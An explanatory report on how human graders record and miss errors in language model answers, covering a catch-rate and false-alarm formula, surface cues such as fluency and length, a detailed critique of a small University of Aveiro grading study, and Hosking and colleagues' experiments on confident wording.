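# Human graders, surface cues and the errors recorded for language models

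## How a grader's record can differ from the errors in an answer

In human grading, people judge the answers given by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The grader may be a paid crowdworker, an expert in the subject, a researcher, or a member of the public who votes on a website for the better of two answers. Developers and researchers use the grades to compare models, choose between versions of their own models, and test whether a model grader (a language model that does the grading) agrees with people.

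Developers also use grades to train models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they first use graders' preferences to build a reward model, which scores how much people would like an answer, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

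A grader may record an error that isn't there or overlook a real one. How often either happens depends partly on features of the answer that have little to do with correctness, such as how confident it sounds.

### Ratings, pairwise choices and checklists

A grader who rates an answer gives it a score, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, the grader reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. With an error checklist, the grader marks which of the listed defects the answer has.

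The company Cohere combined all three when it evaluated its own model, as it reports in *Command A* (2025). Graders saw a request with two answers in random order and scored each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). They could then label common kinds of failure, and finally chose among five options, from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. Cohere merged strong and weak preferences and published a win rate, which is wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o on general requests, Command A's win rate was 50.4%. That figure doesn't show how many errors either model made, since two equally bad models would also split the votes evenly. Training discards similar detail. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them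 to a binary signal for the reward model.

Checklists produce something closer to an error count than overall ratings do. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers ten yes/no questions about each answer, including whether it refused a reasonable request, repeated itself, contradicted itself or got facts wrong. A different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Error counts still depend on the evaluator. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), evaluators who marked errors in the same translations recorded widely different totals, even for major errors alone.

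Graders still disagree when they are experts and take their time. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Oversight may explain some of the disagreements, but the experts also weighed structure, style and aesthetics, on which competent people can differ without being mistaken. Disagreement between graders is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they miss.

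### Actual and recorded errors

An actual error is a defect in the answer. Establishing one requires a reference judgement, which is a more careful check than the grading under study. Researchers might have an expert read the answer, compare it with a known answer, or run computer code to see whether it works. The reference judgement can also be imperfect. Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves as a reference, and they concede that these annotations are not strictly unbiased.

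A recorded error is a defect that a grader, an answer key, a test or a scoring rule flags in an answer, whether or not the answer has it. A missed error is a defect in the answer that the grading does not record, and a false alarm is a defect recorded for an answer that has none.

Suppose that every answer is either faulty or sound, and that the grader marks each one as faulty or leaves it unmarked. Let *e* be the actual error rate, the share of answers that are faulty. The catch rate *s* is the share of faulty answers that the grader marks, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of sound answers that the grader marks. Faulty answers then contribute *e·s* to the record, and sound answers, which make up the remaining 1 − *e*, contribute (1 − *e*)·*f*. The recorded error rate *r* is the sum:

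r = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Statisticians have long used this relation for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, in terms of the share of correct answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a version for failure rates. The derivation is the same whether the grader is a person or a program. With good estimates of *s* and *f*, one can also estimate *e* from *r*.

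Now take two invented models, of which model B writes more persuasively. The counts are for 1,000 answers from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error rate (*e*) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Catch rate (*s*) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Faulty answers that the grader marks | 240 | 200 |
| Faulty answers that the grader misses | 60 | 200 |
| Sound answers that the grader marks | 70 | 30 |
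| Recorded error rate (*r*) | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Model B's true error rate is ten percentage points higher than Model A's, but its recorded rate is eight points lower. Model A's recorded rate is close to its true rate only because the 60 errors the grader missed nearly cancel the 70 false alarms. In total, the grader misjudged 130 of Model A's 1,000 answers.

Careless grading alone cannot reverse the order. Writing the formula as *r* = *f* + *e*(*s* − *f*) shows that if both models face the same catch rate and the same false-alarm rate, and *s* is larger than *f*, the model with more actual errors always gets more recorded ones. Poor grading then only shrinks the gap. With model A's rates applied to both, model B would score 0.38 against 0.31, so a ten-point difference in actual errors would be recorded as seven points. The order reverses only if the rates differ between the models, though they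 can differ by less than in the table. With a false-alarm rate of 0.10 for both, a catch rate below 0.625 for model B is enough.

The balance between the two kinds of mistake also shifts with the quality of the model. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader accepts 30% of the incorrect answers and rejects 10% of the correct ones. Such a grader records too few errors when more than a quarter of the answers are incorrect, and too many when fewer are. If a very good model gives only 2% incorrect answers and the grader makes mistakes at the same rates as for model A, the recorded error rate is 11.4%, and about six of every seven recorded errors are false alarms. Lee and colleagues warn users of model graders that some reported improvements may reflect such biases rather than real gains.

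### Why graders rely on surface cues

The catch rate might differ between two models partly because graders respond to surface cues, which are features they can see without checking the content, such as fluency, confident tone, length, formatting or the number of citations. These cues add to an answer's plausibility, meaning how likely it seems to be right to a reader who has not checked it. Graders are sometimes right to consider them. For example, the experts in GDPval were entitled to count the layout of a slide deck, because it is part of what a client pays for. But a grader makes a mistake when they take the layout as evidence that the figures on the slides are correct.

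Because checking facts takes effort, Hosking and colleagues expected graders to take shortcuts and judge answers on fluency or complex language rather than on facts they would have to look up. Their agreement figures are consistent with this. On a standard measure that reaches 1 when graders agree completely, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, which is visible at a glance, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

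Psychologists have found that people tend to believe statements that feel easy to take in, a feeling they call processing fluency. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when the letters were in highly visible blue or red than in green, yellow or light blue, though the colour had no bearing on whether the statements were true. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put the effect of having encountered a statement before at 0.49.

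Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease of reading is a reliable guide to truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true, because people process familiar statements more easily. They also describe an experiment in which participants first saw easy-to-read falsehoods and hard-to-read truths, and afterwards took ease as a sign of falsehood. So people can unlearn the habit when the evidence goes against it. Language models can write smoothly whether or not they are right, which ought to make smoothness a weak guide to the truth of their answers, but a grader who rarely learns which answers were wrong has little chance to discover this. This extrapolates from experiments that used single short statements participants could not look up, whereas a grader of a long answer can often look things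 up.

The grader's overall impression is a third influence. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) examined ratings of employees at two large industrial corporations. The scores for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all very highly correlated, and to a similar degree. He concluded that the raters felt a person was rather good or rather inferior in general, and that this feeling influenced their rating of each quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

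Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlated ratings do not prove a halo effect, since good qualities may really go together. They had 118 students each watch one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who came across as warm in one and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Their ratings of his mannerisms and accent shifted in the same direction. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both, so how he looked on film did not explain the difference. When asked, most students denied that their liking for him had affected the other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed that his looks and accent had made them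 dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of his looks and accent. If graders of model answers are like these students, asking them whether style influenced their marks will not establish whether it did.

Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with answers that the same model had written to different requests. This mismatch makes an answer less relevant, but it doesn't make its facts less accurate or add self-contradictions. Crowdworkers nevertheless marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the mismatched answers. Some may have judged the facts against the wrong request, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms, but that would hardly explain the extra contradictions. The result looks like criteria collapse, in which a grader scores several distinct criteria from one overall impression.

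A good impression makes the grader less inclined to mark errors, whether the answer is sound or faulty. This halo effect lowers both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, as with model B in the table.

### What makes a task dense

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) hold that error is "co-constructed" by a plausible answer and a reader's shortcuts. They report that graders relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser. Task density is how much a grader must check per judgement. It combines the length of the answer, the number of claims in it, the difficulty of its content and the number of criteria the grader has to apply, which can all vary separately.

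Longer answers often make more claims, but a long answer may contain only one assertion and a short one may contain a dozen dates. *FActScore* (2023) splits a long answer into "atomic facts" and reports the percentage that a given source of knowledge supports. In the paper's illustration, one model scores 66.7% and another 10.0%, where a single verdict on the whole answer would give both zero. The number of claims affects the grader, but it also affects how many answers actually contain an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 10% of answers with five claims contain an error, compared with about 64% of answers with fifty.

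Difficulty here means how much a grader must know to check a claim. A two-line proof may make only one claim, but most people could not grade it. Cohere separated its requests partly by difficulty. The general requests needed no deep technical expertise, while the reasoning requests mostly called for undergraduate knowledge of a science or mathematics subject. A grader who lacks the necessary knowledge may turn to surface cues even with plenty of time, because rereading the answer does not supply that knowledge.

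The number of criteria depends on the request and on the grading form. Cohere counted the separate demands in each request, so a request for a summary with a length limit scored 2. The grader has to verify each demand. A form can add to this work by asking ten questions about an answer, but a grader who gives only a single score still has to weigh all the criteria. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people are bad at condensing a lengthy answer and a complex set of criteria into one number. It cites work by Shankar and colleagues (2024), who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the answers they happen to see. This change in standards during grading is called evaluation drift. It can make the catch rate and the false-alarm rate differ between the first answers and the last, even if one person graded them all.

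## The Aveiro study: three graders, four chatbots, three rounds

A small experiment at the University of Aveiro in Portugal is the source of the claims that graders rely more on surface cues as tasks become denser, and that a model and its reader produce error together. Oliveira and colleagues ran it in 2025 to find out which errors in chatbot answers people miss and why, and they published it that December. Three graders judged the answers of four chatbots in three rounds, and two analysts compared the grading with their own reading of the same answers. The paper describes dozens of individual cases, which are its most useful part. The comparison between rounds is much weaker and can't support the claim about density.

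### The team and the chatbots

Six researchers in communication technology took part, two of them professors and four doctoral candidates. One, the manager, put the questions to the chatbots and removed the chatbots' names from the answers. Three graded the answers, and the other two, the analysts, wrote the questions and interpreted the results. The paper also has six authors, so the graders were very probably among them. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the participants knew the purpose of the experiment. This makes the errors the graders missed more significant, because they knew the study was about overlooked errors and had reason to look closely. It also means that the graders had a stake in the result.

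The manager replaced the names of the chatbots and graders with codes, which changed each round. Graders did not know which chatbot had written an answer and did not see one another's marks. The analysts did not know which chatbot had written an answer or which grader had written a comment. They graded the answers themselves before reading the graders' comments, because an error looks more obvious once somebody has pointed it out. The blinding may still have been incomplete, because when a chatbot offered a shareable link to the conversation, the manager stored it with the answer. Such links usually contain the name of the service, and the paper does not mention whether the manager removed them before grading.

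The team tried six free chatbots in February 2025 and kept three for the study: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It then added LeChat, from the French company Mistral. The team wanted chatbots from more than one part of the world, partly because the trial had produced poor answers about small countries such as Portugal. An overview table in the text version of the paper lists Claude and CoPilot in place of DeepSeek and LeChat. The table is probably left over from an earlier plan, since Claude and CoPilot were in the February trial but the case descriptions and the appendix consistently have DeepSeek and LeChat.

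Every question went into a new session so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. The team had meant to switch off web search, but Gemini had no option to do so, so the manager switched it on for all four chatbots. The manager could use the other three without logging in and through a service that made the connection appear to come from Europe. Gemini allowed neither, so the manager created a throwaway account for it.

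### Three rounds with three different forms

In round 1 the chatbots answered ten questions, many of them about public events such as the Olympic Games and the Oscars. One was "What public health problem stained the 2024 Olympic Games?" The graders scored each answer on 16 criteria, such as Correctness, Depth, Relevance and Bias, each with a guiding question. They used a five-point Likert scale, which ran from "never" to "always" for most criteria, and explained their scores in writing.

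In round 1, the team noticed that graders were sometimes dissatisfied with factually correct answers, so for round 2 it added four questions about the graders' own experience, such as whether the answer had satisfied them. To lighten the graders' load, it removed the names of the criteria and kept only the questions, now 20 in total. The seven prompts dealt with everyday problems, including the blackout in Portugal and Spain on 28 April 2025 and the rights of passengers whose bus is late. The team had concluded that the chatbots had learned the solutions to common riddles in training, so it looked for problems without a ready answer on the web, which meant that the analysts had no ready answer to grade against either.

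In round 3, the only question about each answer was whether the grader had noticed any incorrect content, flaws or gaps. Graders ticked yes or no, and described the problem if they ticked yes. The team designed the six prompts to mislead, mostly by asking about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. The set also included a problem about the area of a triangle and a request for a paragraph of a given length.

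| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10, on real events | 7, on everyday problems | 6, mostly on things that do not exist |
| Form | 16 named criteria, scored 1 to 5 | 20 questions without criterion names, scored 1 to 5 | One yes/no question |
| Answers per grader | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Scores or verdicts per grader, at most | 640 | 560 | 24 |

The last two rows are calculated from the design, assuming that every grader judged all four answers to each prompt. The effective number is lower for round 1. Someone made a mistake when pasting the citations into the grading material, so the team left the three criteria about them out of its analysis of that round, which leaves 13 criteria and 520 scores.

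### Errors that the graders missed

In answer to the bus question, LeChat wrote 386 words, DeepSeek 910, ChatGPT 914 and Gemini 1,551. The graders were satisfied with Gemini's answer overall, and the analysts suspected this was because it was dense. The analysts judged that the extra words had not brought better information, and warned that a dense text with many references can create an "illusion of validity".

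The more serious errors, however, were in the shortest answer, LeChat's. It included airline rules, listed refund options unrelated to delays, and gave a wrong number for the bus company. None of the graders reported these errors. They were less satisfied with this answer than with the others, but they complained that LeChat had not consulted the bus company's website. According to the appendix, they also gave the answer the maximum score, presumably on criteria other than satisfaction. If graders missed errors because answers were long, these should have been the easiest to find.

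DeepSeek's answer about the blackout involved a much longer list of references, and the analysts counted 48 missing sources. Its average score was close to 5. The analysts said that no grader mentioned the missing sources, and wondered whether polished phrases such as "perfect storm" had made the graders indifferent to them. But the same passage in the appendix reports that one grader, A2, remarked that not all the references were there and added that the two available ones were credible. So at least one grader noticed the gap and was content with the remaining sources. Oliveira and colleagues also leave open whether DeepSeek failed to supply the links or the manager lost them while copying the answer, as happened to citations in round 1. If the manager lost them, the study's material was defective and DeepSeek was not at fault.

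Other oversights are harder to explain. Gemini answered a teacher's question about classroom practice and regulations as if the teacher were Portuguese, then discussed Beijing, and no grader noticed. ChatGPT used data that ended in 2023 to answer why crime was rising in Portugal, and all three graders gave it a positive score. DeepSeek's answer to the same question cited nothing later than 2021, and only one grader mentioned credibility as a problem. When asked how the March 2025 changes to Portugal's health service affected patients, ChatGPT described a scheme for doctors, citing a 2021 article. The graders did not raise this under Correctness.

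Some of the other cases in round 2 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analysts often contrasted a grader's satisfaction with the quality of the sources. The form had a separate block for satisfaction, which graders were to answer from their own perspective and experience, before a block that called for neutral judgement. A grader can be satisfied with an answer without having judged its sources to be current. Only a high score on the neutral questions, or no complaint where the form invited one, shows that the grader missed something.

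The invented UNESCO charter was a cleaner test of the graders, since anyone can check whether the charter exists. LeChat answered that the charter, "adopted in May 2025", had introduced several key changes, and gave references that did not support this. Oliveira and colleagues cite the answer as an example of how a chatbot can state a falsehood with persuasive confidence, but all three graders caught the error.

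Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field of AI and education. No grader reported a fault. The analysts did, reasoning that a charter that does not exist cannot have changed anything, so whatever followed was speculation. The paper presents the graders' silence as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems even when they are wrong. But it is debatable whether the graders missed an error, because someone who asks about a charter that does not exist may well want to hear what UNESCO has published instead. When DeepSeek also denied that the charter existed and then referred to other documents, the analysts accepted that the references could be "an added value", though they might confuse the reader.

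The AI & Democracy Summit is a clearer case, because the team invented it and placed it in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini said that the summit had taken place and described its outcomes. Its references were credible, but they covered topics that such a summit might have discussed, not the summit itself. Not all the graders noticed that the event was invented when they read this answer, but all three did when they read ChatGPT's. Each grader judged four answers to the same question, so an accurate answer from one chatbot could alert them to a false answer from another. The paper does not report the order in which they read the answers, so a grader may have learned the truth only after marking Gemini's.

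### Sound answers that the graders marked down

The graders also objected to answers in which the analysts found nothing wrong, and brevity was often the reason. In round 1 a grader wrote that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the analysts considered the answer clear and complete. Another complained that the chatbot had named only one public health problem at the Olympics when there had been several, although the question had asked for one.

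In round 3 such objections became recorded errors, because graders had to tick yes or no. Asked about laws restricting AI in public schools, LeChat answered that there was no law against it and referred to an existing Portuguese measure. The analysts thought this was correct, but all three graders ticked yes. In their written explanations, one found the information out of date, another found it incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic. Judged by the ticks alone, this would look like one of the most certain errors in the study, because the graders were unanimous.

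LeChat also answered correctly that the Brussels summit did not exist. Grader A3 reported a fault without giving a reason. A2 wrote a comment that contradicted the answer, and the analysts read this comment as a wish for more information. In the triangle problem, A2 objected that Gemini had presented the calculation in Python, a programming language. The analysts thought A2 would have found this hard to use even if the result was right. A3 faulted DeepSeek's solution partly for having no references, which a calculation does not need.

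Not all of these are strictly false alarms, because the form covered "flaws or gaps" as well as incorrect content, and a solution that a lay reader cannot follow arguably has a flaw. The form's breadth also makes the paper's one overall figure hard to interpret. Graders reported incorrect content, flaws or gaps in more than 55% of the cases in round 3, which combines fabricated events with missing references and inconvenient presentation. The paper does not report how many of these reports the analysts upheld. It also does not include a verdict for each answer, so readers cannot calculate the graders' catch rate or false-alarm rate.

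Together, the two kinds of mistake suggest a preference for fuller answers. The graders rarely objected to unnecessary information. When LeChat planned a spring trip to Japan for someone who could travel only in mid-May, it suggested three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would usually have gone. All three graders rated the answer as relevant. But the analysts also listed a case from round 1 in which everyone gave a high Depth score to a DeepSeek answer that was far too exhaustive for its purpose. According to the form, Depth was about whether an answer covered all the critical aspects of the question, so an exhaustive answer deserves a high score even if it is tiresome to read.

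### Confused criteria and shifting standards

The analysts read the graders' explanations and found that graders often justified a score on one criterion with reasons that belonged to another. The following rows come from the analysts' table of these confusions. Groundedness meant that an answer rested on true facts, Entailment that its steps followed from one another, and Agreement that it justified its information and did not contradict itself.

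| Criterion | Confused in round 1 with | Confused in round 2 with |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Depth, Bias, Consistency | Up-to-dateness |
| Relevance | Agreement, Depth, Bias, Consistency, Entailment | (none listed) |
| Depth | Bias, Agreement, Disambiguation, Correctness, Naturalness | Comprehensiveness |
| Up-to-dateness | Depth, Disambiguation | Groundedness |
| Toxicity | Groundedness | (none listed) |

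Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the graders compressed a detailed set of criteria into a few overall impressions of completeness, clarity and natural style, which would be criteria collapse. But part of the confusion was in the forms. The guiding question for Up-to-dateness in round 1 was whether the chatbot had provided the information "without any indication of the lack of data to obtain the answer", which does not mention dates. A grader who considered whether the answer was complete, and whom the analysts recorded as confusing Up-to-dateness with Depth, had followed the form. The question for Agreement covered both whether the answer justified its information and whether it was free of contradictions, so the grader who found some data "not fully justified" may have been answering it. Depth and Comprehensiveness, which the table treats as two criteria, share a single entry and question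 on both forms.

The direction of the scale also varied in round 1. A 5 was the best score for Entailment, where it meant that the answer's steps always followed from one another, but the worst for Bias, where it meant that the answer always showed prejudice. The team reports that graders sometimes combined positive scores with negative comments, as you would expect if they lost track of which end of the scale was good. In round 2 the team reworded these questions so that 5 was always the best score. The analysts still found scores that did not fit the explanations, so the direction of the scale can't account for all the mismatches.

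To demonstrate criteria collapse, researchers would have to show that scores on different criteria rise and fall together when they should not. Hosking and colleagues did something like this when they made answers less relevant and saw the marks for factual errors change. The Aveiro paper includes no such manipulation and no correlations between scores. Its evidence is that graders put their reasons under the wrong headings, which can happen because they had one overall impression or because they understood the headings differently from the analysts.

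Oliveira and colleagues also report evaluation drift, describing graders who read literally in round 1, paid more attention to references in round 2, became more analytical in round 3 and grew more tolerant of speculation over time. The increased attention to references has a simpler explanation, since the citations in the round 1 material were faulty. The more analytical attitude in round 3 is also unsurprising, because graders were asked to record only faults on the form. To detect drift, the team would have had to give graders some of the same answers again later, on the same form.

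Judgments within a single round give better evidence of inconsistency. In round 2, LeChat's and DeepSeek's answers to the teacher's question both assumed that the teacher was in the United States. The graders disliked this in LeChat's answer and minded it less in DeepSeek's. ChatGPT's answer assumed Switzerland, and the graders' satisfaction fell considerably. The graders also disagreed about the same answer. On a question in that round about how to travel to a meeting on time, one grader gave an answer the minimum score for Relevance because it contained no actual train schedule. Another made nearly the same complaint but gave the middle score, and the third gave the maximum without comment. The recorded error can therefore be large or small even when two graders notice the same defect.

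### The "porous zone"

In many cases the analysts could not decide whether to blame the chatbot or the grader. Oliveira and colleagues place these cases in a "porous zone" between a model's output and its evaluation, and describe three mechanisms that operate there.

One possible explanation is that readers tend to trust fluent, well-structured answers, and so fill in gaps, reconcile contradictions and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. DeepSeek's answer about emigrating to Portugal, for example, first presented a job contract as the way into the country and later mentioned a visa for people seeking work. No grader remarked on the contradiction. They may have missed it, or assumed that both routes exist and that the chatbot had explained them badly.

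Another mechanism is keyword matching. A chatbot that picks up a country's name or an institution's acronym from the question can return material that contains those words but is otherwise barely relevant. When DeepSeek looked for Portuguese rules on AI in schools, its sources included documents approved in Cyprus and a course sponsored by "Microsoft Portugal". A grader who skims the answer may see the expected words and conclude that it is on topic. There is little evidence that the graders made this mistake, however, and in round 3 they complained several times that the chatbots were using the words of the question as loose search terms.

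The remaining mechanism is that readers gradually come to judge an answer by its general usefulness. Once it seems on topic and informative, they become less likely to check its dates, details and causal claims. This fits the Japan itinerary and the graders' general tolerance for chatbots that offered alternatives when they could not answer the actual question.

All three mechanisms would lead graders to catch a smaller share of the errors in answers that read well. But the analysts inferred these mechanisms from scores and comments, because nobody recorded what the graders looked up or how long they spent on an answer. Oliveira and colleagues concede that the motives behind the evaluations are not always obvious. A grader who left no comment may have trusted the fluent text, but may also have been tired, lacked the knowledge to see the problem, or seen it and thought it too small to report.

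The paper moves from these mechanisms to its larger claim that error is co-constructed, or a "hermeneutic event", meaning that it arises in interpretation. Whether that is a good account of error in general is a philosophical question for later, but these cases are simpler to describe. LeChat's number for the bus company was wrong before any grader read it, and the graders missed the error. The graders also recorded an error in LeChat's answer about AI in schools, which was correct.

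### Did surface cues matter more as tasks became denser?

According to the paper's abstract, graders "increasingly relied on surface cues" as tasks became denser. The team lacked the evidence to support this because it neither used tasks of increasing density nor measured how much graders relied on surface cues in each task.

Oliveira and colleagues never define or measure density. One component, the number of criteria, rose from 16 questions per answer in round 1 to 20 in round 2, then fell to one in round 3. The number of prompts fell throughout. A grader gave several hundred scores in each of the first two rounds but at most 24 verdicts in round 3, because the team wanted to reduce the time and effort of grading. Round 3 may have been harder in another respect, since a grader had to suspect that the thing in the question did not exist. The paper gives word counts for the answers to only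 one prompt, so readers cannot tell whether answers became longer. The tasks therefore became denser in some ways and lighter in others, with no single direction of change against which to test the claim.

The kind of question, the form, the month and the workload all changed from round to round. The chatbots may have changed as well, because the team could not control updates during data collection. If graders did behave differently in round 3, any of these changes could be the reason.

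The paper doesn't count how often graders relied on surface cues either. One of the main cues it discusses is the number of references, for which round 1 provides no usable baseline. The analysts also changed how they looked for missed errors. In round 1 they concentrated on answers with a comment or a score other than 1 or 5. They would therefore tend to miss a faulty answer that all three graders had given a 5 without comment, even though this is a clear case of a missed error. In round 2 they examined every case and checked the references too, so they were bound to find more errors that the graders had overlooked.

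If anything, the available counts suggest that confusion did not grow with the number of criteria. The paper's complete table of confused criteria lists 26 confusions for round 1 and 7 for round 2, even though graders answered more questions about each answer in round 2. The drop might reflect the improved wording, the smaller number of prompts or practice. In round 3, all three graders caught the false answer about the UNESCO charter.

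The analysts are more cautious in the appendix than in the abstract. They write that their observations "may indicate" that contradictions are harder to find in longer answers, and they label it an assumption that a large amount of information gives graders a false sense of security. Both ideas are reasonable, and researchers can test them by giving graders comparable answers that differ only in length or difficulty, as controlled studies have done. The Aveiro rounds were too different from one another to test either idea this way.

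### The analysts as the reference judgement

The paper's claims about what graders missed all depend on the analysts' reading. The analysts had an advantage over the graders because they had written the questions and knew which ones contained traps. Their judgement is probably sound on points readers can check, such as whether a summit exists or what a web page contains, but it is open to dispute on others.

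When asked what social obstacles a Brazilian might face in Portugal, Gemini answered that the country was generally welcoming but that "some negative stereotypes or prejudices towards immigrants can exist". The analysts recorded this as bias that the graders had failed to assess properly, and added that it would be bias whether or not it was true. But the question was about obstacles, and reporting that some people are prejudiced is different from being prejudiced. The source, a single blog entry, was a better ground for objection. If the graders were right to see no bias here, the paper counts the analysts' false alarm as an error that the graders missed.

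The analysts also made at least one factual mistake. In discussing the answers about AI in schools, they describe the EU's AI Act as a directive or guideline that a government may or may not implement. The Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. In discussing LeChat's answer to the bus question, they write in the main text that passengers could not get a full refund by asking before departure, but in the appendix they treat such refunds as available in specific cases. The paper does not report how often the two analysts agreed with each other, which would give some idea of how often they were unsure.

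*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, a study of 15 countries, had one group of experts write reference texts on each topic. A second group, who had not helped to draft the texts, used them for orientation when scoring the chatbots, so that nobody would evaluate against their own work. In Aveiro, by contrast, the same two people wrote the questions, graded the answers and decided what the graders' marks meant. But they formed their own view of each answer before reading anyone else's, which prevented the graders' comments from shaping it.

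### Conceded limitations and later work

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge most of the practical limitations. They describe the group as small, specialised and from one institution, and the set of prompts as limited. They mention the lost citations, the web search that they could not switch off, and the possible updates to the chatbots. They also warn that their interpretation depends on how they framed the material. Most importantly, they acknowledge that both graders and analysts reported an overwhelming cognitive load throughout the process, which means the reference judgement also came from tired people. The team thinks this load probably amplified the effects it describes.

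Readers can still verify individual cases. Three academics who knew that the study was about overlooked errors failed to report a wrong number, airline rules in an answer about buses, and a passage about Beijing in an answer for a Portuguese teacher. All three also recorded a fault in an answer that the analysts found correct. These cases show that educated, motivated graders make both kinds of mistake. They don't show how often this happens, and three people's habits may not be typical.

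The chatbots' error rate has probably changed since. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 factual questions to six newer chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using same-day news from six regional BBC services. The best systems answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's account of the test, lists Gemini 3 Flash first with 95.6%. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for Hindi, so the regional unevenness that the Aveiro team noticed in its February trial had not disappeared. However, the multiple-choice questions had a fixed answer key, so the test did not cover human grading or the long free answers that the Aveiro graders read.

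Two conceptual papers from 2026 also discuss the idea that people and models produce misunderstandings together. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* argues that people tend to treat their conclusions as facts, that models express knowledge and speculation with the same fluency, and that each weakness makes the other worse. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* describes six ways joint interpretation can fail, including judging its quality by whatever is easy to measure, such as local accuracy or user satisfaction. Both papers argue for concepts close to the porous zone, but neither repeats the Aveiro experiment with more graders or a fixed form.

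## Confident wording and missed factual errors

The rounds of the Aveiro study differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single surface cue on graders. Two years earlier, Hosking and colleagues had deliberately varied one cue. They instructed language models to sound more or less confident, then compared the errors crowdworkers recorded with those the researchers found when checking a sample themselves. In a preliminary experiment, they measured how much a factual error affects the ratings of people who judge only an answer's overall quality.

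### What a factual error costs in the overall score

Four language models wrote most of the 900 texts in the preliminary experiment, and people wrote the rest. Each text summarised a news article, described a product from its specification, or explained how to do something. Crowdworkers read two answers to the same request side by side, with one group marking errors and a separate group giving overall scores. Each answer appeared in four of these comparisons, and an error generally counted if most of the graders had marked it.

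Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of recorded error takes off the overall score.

| Recorded error | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Ignoring a required format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Misrepresenting information in the request | 0.21 |
| Self-contradiction, overstepping a chatbot's role, poor language, harmful content | 0 |

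The errors with zero weight were rare, and the method, lasso regression, sets the weight of a weak predictor to exactly zero, so the zeros do not show that people tolerate harmful answers.

The low weight for factual errors has at least two possible explanations. People may care less about a wrong fact than about a refusal, or they may not have noticed the wrong fact. The second probably explains much of the low weight, because the instructions for marking errors were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, while the instructions for rating were only to judge how happy a user would be with the answer. The error marks were also unreliable. Graders agreed least about factual errors, and if many of the answers they marked were in fact correct, the measured average loss would be too small. A factual error that everyone had noticed would probably lower the rating by more than 0.35 points. For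 a developer who has only the overall scores, the explanation makes no difference, because either way a model could make more factual errors without its scores falling much.

The overall scores from people who had first marked errors followed the recorded errors more closely than the scores from people who had only rated. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which someone who has just worked through a list of errors gives them more weight. People may also keep their scores consistent with the errors they have just marked.

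This experiment had no reference judgement, so nobody knows how many of the recorded errors were real. Crowdworkers recorded factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the four models. Either the human writers were less accurate than 2023 language models, or the graders more often marked correct statements as errors in the human-written texts.

### Irrelevant answers that seemed inaccurate

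This experiment also included the mismatched answers, in which crowdworkers marked extra factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues added them to test whether graders were paying attention. Graders rated the mismatched answer below the one next to it over 97% of the time, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the extra errors they marked.

Under the graders' instructions, an answer with correct but irrelevant information should lose marks for relevance but still pass on factuality and contradiction.

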